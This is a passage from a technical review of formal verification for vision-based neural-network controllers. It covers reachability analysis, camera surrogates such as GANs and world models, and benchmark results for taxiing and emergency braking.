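The guard lowered the calculated probability of breaking either limit. This supports the claim that more accurate perception makes the loop safer. But the guard does not check local robustness, so the study does not test whether certificates would have the same effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that robustness checks could serve as guards. They could not use existing checks here, partly because TaxiNet outputs quantities instead of classes and they had no access to its training data. The argument for robustness therefore also depends on the correlation between local robustness and accuracy described earlier.

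The confusion counts also show that some errors matter less than others. When the aircraft was far to the left, TaxiNet gave the correct position class for only 25% of the images. For another 36%, it placed the aircraft slightly to the left, but the controller gives the same steering command for both positions. It placed the aircraft on the centre line for the remaining 38%, and never on the right.

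The calculated probabilities depend on strong assumptions. The images must represent those seen in operation, and errors must be independent of one another given the aircraft's state. But a shadow or a dirty lens could cause the same error in frame after frame. Assuming independence also makes the guard's retries look very effective. With 17.9% of images failing the check, the chance that all ten allowed attempts fail is about 1 in 30 million if the attempts are independent, but much higher in persistent fog. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by estimating error frequencies separately for each environmental condition.

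Sampling error adds uncertainty. PRISM could analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, but the program that computed confidence intervals could not get beyond four steps in two hours. It also left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified a heading to the left as one to the right in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence this rules out only error rates above about 0.14%.

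### Proofs for controllers that read the state

Verifiers can prove safety for whole control loops if the controller receives the state as numbers instead of an image. The observation map then leaves the state unchanged, so the verifier only has to bound the network and the equations of motion.

The usual method computes reachable sets. The verifier starts with the set of all permitted initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step. It repeats this from the new set until the last step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe. The sets must be larger than the true ones to be computable, and the excess can grow at every step.

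For example, suppose the vehicle has no drift and its controller receives the true distance p, which is initially between 9 and 10 m. The controller's correction is 0.2p, which is between 1.8 and 2 m. A verifier that treats the two ranges as independent computes a next distance between 7 and 8.2 m, although the true next distance is 0.8p, between 7.2 and 8 m. The true range narrows by 20% at each step, while the computed range widens by 20%. After 20 steps, the true range is about 1 cm wide and the computed range is 38 m wide, extending far beyond the 10 m limits. Expressing the correction as a linear function of p avoids the problem, because the subtraction then gives exactly 0.8p.

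Practical tools are therefore designed to preserve these relationships. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which are polynomials with guaranteed error limits, for the motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other tools on 12 benchmarks. ARCH-COMP is an annual competition that does not rank its participants. The table shows some of the results, with running times in seconds. A dash means the report lists no result.

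| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training on sets | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
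| Aeroplane | refuted, 6.8 | refuted, 6.1 | – | refuted, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

These proofs cover every starting state in a set and every moment of a run. In the first benchmark, the lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead and suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds.

Robust training can make safety proofs faster. In the robot benchmark, the designers trained one controller on individual states and another on whole sets of possible states. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the first as the second. However, robust training does not guarantee that a controller meets its specification. In a double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the controller labelled "more robust" violated its specification, while two proved the "less robust" one safe. The "more robust" controller had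 to meet stricter limits.

In other comparisons, the network stayed the same but the result depended on parts of the loop outside it. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a collision risk if the pilot chose the worst. A single pendulum met its specification when the controller updated its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a violation.

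The tools still have difficulty with long runs and wide ranges of starting states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for starting ranges one hundredth as wide as required. For a cart balancing a pole, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, CORA succeeded with each starting range reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. On the docking benchmark, simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably.

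The controllers are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, while each TaxiNet image contains 216,000 values. Verifiers for single images handle more than 100,000 inputs, so input size isn't the only obstacle. A reachability tool would have to bound every pixel as a function of the aircraft's state, but it has no equation for how the camera produces the pixels from that state. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues described the verification of vision-based control loops as still largely open.

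## Verifying a controller together with a model of its camera

A developer who has no equation for the camera can substitute a perception surrogate, a function g that takes the vehicle's state and a few numbers describing the conditions, and returns an image. If a verifier can bound every operation in g, then g, the controller and the equations of motion together form one function from a state and conditions to the next state. Because the pixels are only intermediate values, this function has few inputs, so the usual linear bounds and branch and bound can handle it.

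### Joining the camera model to the loop

The vehicle from the previous section steers back by a fifth of its estimated distance from the centre line and drifts 0.05 m to the right at every step. Suppose its camera has a single pixel with brightness 0.5 + 0.04p + z, where p is the true distance and z is a change in lighting of up to 0.1 in either direction. The network computes the estimate 25(x − 0.5) from the brightness x, which equals p + 25z. The joined function is therefore

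p(t+1) = p − 0.2(p + 25z) + 0.05 = 0.8p − 5z + 0.05.

If p is between 9 and 10 m, this gives a next distance between 6.75 and 8.55 m. Treating the position and the steering command as independent would widen the range to between 6.55 and 8.75 m.

From any distance up to 10 m, the next distance is at most 8.55 m, so the vehicle stays within its limits even if the lighting changes by up to 0.1 at every step. The proof doesn't cover larger changes. If a shadow darkened the pixel by 0.4 when the vehicle was at 10 m, the image would look like the view from the centre line, and the vehicle would drift past its limit.

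Camera models differ in the images they can produce from one state, and therefore in what a proof assumes about the real camera:

| Camera model | Images from one state | Assumption behind the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric formula | Those the formula gives | The scene contains only the modelled objects and changes |
| Generative adversarial network | One for each setting of a few latent numbers | These include every image the camera can deliver |
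| Deterministic world model | Exactly one | Conditions never change the image |
| Stochastic world model | One for each setting of named conditions | No other condition matters |
| Perception contract | None, only a range of permitted estimates | The network's estimate is always in the range |

### Formulas for simple scenes

In an ideal camera, an object's distance from the centre of the image is the focal length times its sideways distance, divided by its distance ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway edge 20 m to the side appears 40 pixels from the centre when it is 500 m ahead and 50 pixels when it is 400 m ahead. To verify a controller that lands an aircraft by camera, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), by Santa Cruz and Shoukry, adds this geometry to the controller's network. This turns verification of the whole loop into several robustness queries for existing verifiers. Estornell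 and colleagues point out that the method handles only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift.

Their own method lets each object move separately. Acrobot, one of their test systems, consists of two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates about the end of the first, so its position in the image depends on both angles. The verifier processes each step as follows:

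1. It converts the range of possible states into a range of rotations and shifts for each arm.
2. It uses DeepG, the tool for bounding geometric changes to images, to bound the colour of each arm at every pixel, along with a mask that records how much of the pixel the arm covers.
3. It combines the arms with the background. A pixel that an arm covers by a share α gets α times the arm's colour plus 1 − α times whatever is behind it.
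4. It passes the resulting linear bounds through the controller and the equations of motion, which gives a box of possible next states.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, CartPole (a cart balancing a pole) and Pendulum, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. They obtained useful reachable sets for several steps, whereas earlier methods could not produce any for CartPole or Acrobot under such changes. With the largest images, bounding one step took about 4 seconds for Pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The sets widened with each step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm, and were generally looser for larger images. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each image size also had its own controller, and the controllers for larger images may have behaved less predictably.

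These three simulators draw a few flat shapes on a plain background. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a scene that can be divided into separate objects, and that applying it outside a simulator would require further guarantees.

### Generated images of a taxiway

For scenes without a usable formula, a developer can train a generator on recorded images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also takes the state as input, and a few latent numbers account for differences between images taken from the same state.

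In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues used a conditional GAN to verify a controller that keeps an aircraft near the centre of a taxiway. To make this feasible, they reduced the 200 by 360 pixel colour images to 8 by 16 pixel grey ones, and trained a smaller network to imitate the original generator. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering command over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. They then used the extremes of the state and the command to compute a box of next states, and counted every cell that the box touched as reachable.

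In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified two sources of looseness in this method. Bounding the command separately ignores how it depends on the state, and rounding each box out to whole cells adds states that the aircraft cannot reach. They therefore joined the generator, controller and equations of motion, and also tried rounding only after every second step, which they call unrolling.

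Their first attempt, with the verifier α,β-CROWN, failed because the equations of motion include the tangent of the steering angle. The initial bounds on the angle were so wide that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They succeeded by computing the network's exact output set and enclosing the motion in a linear function with an error term. The table shows how many cells each method counted as reachable:

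| Method | Two steps after starting in one cell | After the set stopped changing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on the command | 55 | 661 |
| Joined, rounding at every step | 40 | 383 |
| Joined, rounding at every second step | 25 | 240 |

The last column is for aircraft that start up to 10 m from the centre line, with headings up to 10 degrees off. All three methods proved that the aircraft converges to a region around the line. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 m of the line, only the two-step method proved that it stays within 10 m. That method took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for the one-step version on the original grid.

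### Emergency braking, cell by cell

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The starting distance ranges from 0 to 60 m and the speed from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A GAN with four latent variables turns the distance into a 32 by 32 pixel grayscale image. One network estimates the distance from this image, and another uses the estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command 20 times a second.

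They ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found unsafe runs from 3,463 cells. For the others, they tried to prove safety with one, two or three steps between roundings, and they repeated the experiment with slower controllers:

| Commands per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved, 1 step | Proved, 2 steps | Proved, 3 steps | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
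| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The number of proofs depends mainly on the time between roundings. At 20 commands per second, a car that receives no braking command slows by only 0.13 m/s per step, while a cell spans 0.3 m/s. Rounding to whole cells can cancel this reduction, so in the one-step analysis a car that is almost stationary 60 m from the obstacle might creep forward until they collide. Over three steps the car slows by at least 0.38 m/s, which is more than one cell. Controllers that issued commands less often were easier to verify for the same reason, but slightly less safe.

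Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole benchmark at 20 commands per second in September 2026, using the same GAN. They falsified 3,464 cells and verified the other 6,536. A cell counts as falsified if any run from it ends in a collision, even if other starting points in the cell are safe. For the remaining cells, they combined several kinds of analysis:

- Forward analysis computes a box of possible states after each step and continues until the car has certainly stopped or might have collided. It does not round the boxes to the grid. If the boxes are too loose, the verifier optimises its linear bounds or splits the cell, for instance into 36 parts, and must then prove every part safe.
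- Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one function, as Cai and colleagues did, so that errors in one step's box do not carry over to the next.
- Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes a set containing every state that could lead to it. The verifier runs forward analysis for part of the way, then checks that the resulting box does not overlap this set.

Forward analysis verified 2,208 cells, optimised bounds and splitting verified 551, symbolic analysis verified 3, and backward analysis verified 3,774. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, of which about 1,030 were spent on cells that Cai and colleagues had not resolved. For comparison, Cai and colleagues report 374 GPU-hours for their three-step analysis of the version with 10 commands per second. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds remain sound despite rounding errors in the software that computes them.

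The equations of motion alone determine the outcome in many of these cells. The car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² without a braking command and at 7.93 m/s² at full braking. From 10 m/s, it therefore stops within 20 m whatever the network does, and it needs about 6.6 m even if the network brakes fully. The network's output affects the outcome only between those distances.

Applying this calculation to the whole grid gives about 3,780 cells that are safe without any braking command. About 3,300 others contain states from which even full braking comes too late. The network can therefore affect whether a cell is safe only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

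Backward analysis verified almost exactly as many cells as are safe without braking, so it probably proved them safe from the equations of motion alone. They include all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe at 20 commands per second, so those earlier proofs are probably weak evidence about the network. The 2,762 cells that the other analyses verified are better evidence of safe vision-based control. The 5,739 cells proved safe at 10 commands per second must also include nearly 2,000 whose safety depends on the network.

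### World models with one image or many

A GAN's latent numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a range of −0.01 to 0.01 represents. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these numbers in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their deterministic world model produces exactly one image for each state.

They train the camera model to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect control. To find those parts, they cover small patches of each training image and measure how much the controller's command changes. Pixels in influential patches get more weight in the training loss. A second loss term penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the real and generated images.

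On three Gym tasks and a braking system, the camera model's images had a squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times smaller than a GAN's. For the same sets of starting states, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower. On average, bounding the camera model and controller caused 67 to 78% of the range's remaining excess width, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

Geng and colleagues therefore split sets of starting states along the variable that most changes the controller's commands in simulated runs. The current image may not show this variable. In CartPole, for example, it can be the cart's speed, which affects later images. With an 800-second limit, their method left 8.2% of CartPole's starting set undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable. It left 55.6% of the braking system's set undecided.

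The analysis is tighter partly because it has fewer images to cover. This is harmless in a simulator that always renders a given state the same way. But on a road, the same distance can produce a bright image at noon and a dark one at dusk, and a proof that assumes one image per state covers at most one of them.

Akinwande and colleagues instead use a world model whose inputs have a physical meaning. For a colour version of the braking benchmark, the only such input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the layout of the image, and the sun's height rescales and shifts the image's colours. The model has 28,591 parameters, and training it on simulated drives through one virtual town took about 30 seconds. A safety proof then covers every sun height in the range, even if the height changes between steps, but it does not cover rain or a different town.

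With this model, they verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 cells left open. They describe this as resolving over 80% of the state space, but the open cells probably make up nearly two thirds of those where the network affects the outcome, because the motion is the same as in the grey version. They estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

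They also replaced the benchmark's distance estimator, which uses attention, with a convolutional one. In a separate test on a block of difficult cells, they compared three estimators, each with a budget of 10 GPU-hours:

| Distance estimator | Parameters | Cells verified | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
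| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate estimator was the hardest to verify, but attention does not make verification impossible. Cai and colleagues had verified 5,707 cells of a colour version with attention at 10 commands per second. After about 3,600 hours of computing, 7.8% of the grid remained unresolved.

### Modelling the estimate instead of the image

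A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable at each state. A verifier can then prove, without generating images, that the loop is safe as long as every estimate is acceptable. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-Based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) proposed approximating perception in this way and measured on images how often the real network's estimates were acceptable.

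For the example vehicle, the next position p − 0.2q + 0.05 must lie between −10 and 10 m, so the estimate q must satisfy

5p − 49.75 ≤ q ≤ 5p + 50.25.

On the centre line, any estimate between −49.75 and 50.25 m is acceptable. At the right-hand limit, q must be at least 0.25 m, so that the vehicle steers back enough to cancel the drift. The contract therefore permits much larger errors in the middle of the road than at its edges.

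However, the share of images that satisfy a contract can be misleading. The network from the previous section that always outputs 0 violates this contract only in the last 5 cm before the right-hand limit. If a developer took test images evenly across the 20 m between the limits, 99.75% of them would satisfy the contract, but the vehicle would drift off the road every time. The test images therefore have to represent the states that the vehicle reaches under the controller.

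### How close are the generated images?

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a controller that is safe with a GAN in place of its camera is not guaranteed to be safe in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

They measured the difference on images they had not used to train their models. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity, which compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

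| Benchmark | Surrogate | Error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison may exaggerate the GANs' errors. Akinwande and colleagues set each GAN's latent numbers to the middle of their range, while the colour world model received the true height of the sun. The training images for the braking GANs are also unpublished and may show different scenes. Even so, the only result that decides all 10,000 cells of the braking benchmark relies on the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. The difference doesn't matter for the cells that are safe without braking, but it does for the other roughly 2,762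 verified cells.

All these frames came from simulators, so the figures do not measure the difference from a physical camera.

### Can a norm ball cover the difference?

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes when a proof that uses a camera model also holds for the real system. For every state and every real condition, some setting of the latent numbers must produce an image within ε of the real one. The verifier then adds a ball of radius ε around every generated image, as with the perturbation sets learned from examples.

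If a computed set contains the real state, then the real image lies in one of the balls the verifier checked. The real command is therefore among those it included, and the next computed set contains the next real state. A real run and the computed sets start from the same state, so the run stays inside those sets.

Norm-ball robustness can therefore help prove the whole loop safe. The difficulty is the size of ε, for which Ma and colleagues do not report a measured value. In the L∞ norm, ε must be at least as large as the biggest error in any pixel, which cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square error. For the colour world model, with the sun's height set correctly, ε would have to be at least 0.118, nearly four times the usual 8/255. For the best taxiing model, even the average error of 0.032 slightly exceeds 8/255, and the largest error is probably much bigger.

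Ma and colleagues also replace the proof for all starting states with a statistical guarantee. They draw starting states at random and verify each against every latent setting. With 2,000 states, the share of all starting states that are safe is at least the verified share minus 3.0 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This margin accounts only for the sampling of starting states, so the guarantee still depends on the assumption about ε.

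Ma and colleagues also use the verifier's bounds in training, giving more weight to starting states that are hard to prove safe. In tests on simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and a one-tenth-scale car in a model town, this raised the guaranteed probability of safety significantly above that of the controllers used for comparison. The generated images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. For the physical car, they adapted the generator with 400 images whose states they had labelled by hand.

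A developer could instead compare whole runs of the real and surrogate systems. Geng and colleagues did this from 20 starting states on each task, with simulated cameras in place of real ones. The average difference in state was at most 0.8% of the range on the three Gym tasks and 4.5% on the braking system. They leave a statistical bound on this difference to future work.

An average difference over 20 runs does not bound the difference in a new run. If the developer instead records the largest difference in 20 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that a new run has at most a 14% chance of exceeding it. Reducing this limit to 1% takes about 300 runs. The developer could then widen the computed sets by the largest recorded difference and check that they still avoid the unsafe states.

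But 300 real runs that all end safely would show, with the same confidence and without a surrogate or a proof, that at least 99% of runs are safe. The surrogate is more useful if the developer measures the camera model's error separately from any controller, because the same measurements can then support proofs for new controllers and new safety limits. A model trained to reproduce one controller's commands, like Geng and colleagues' model, would need new checks for each controller.
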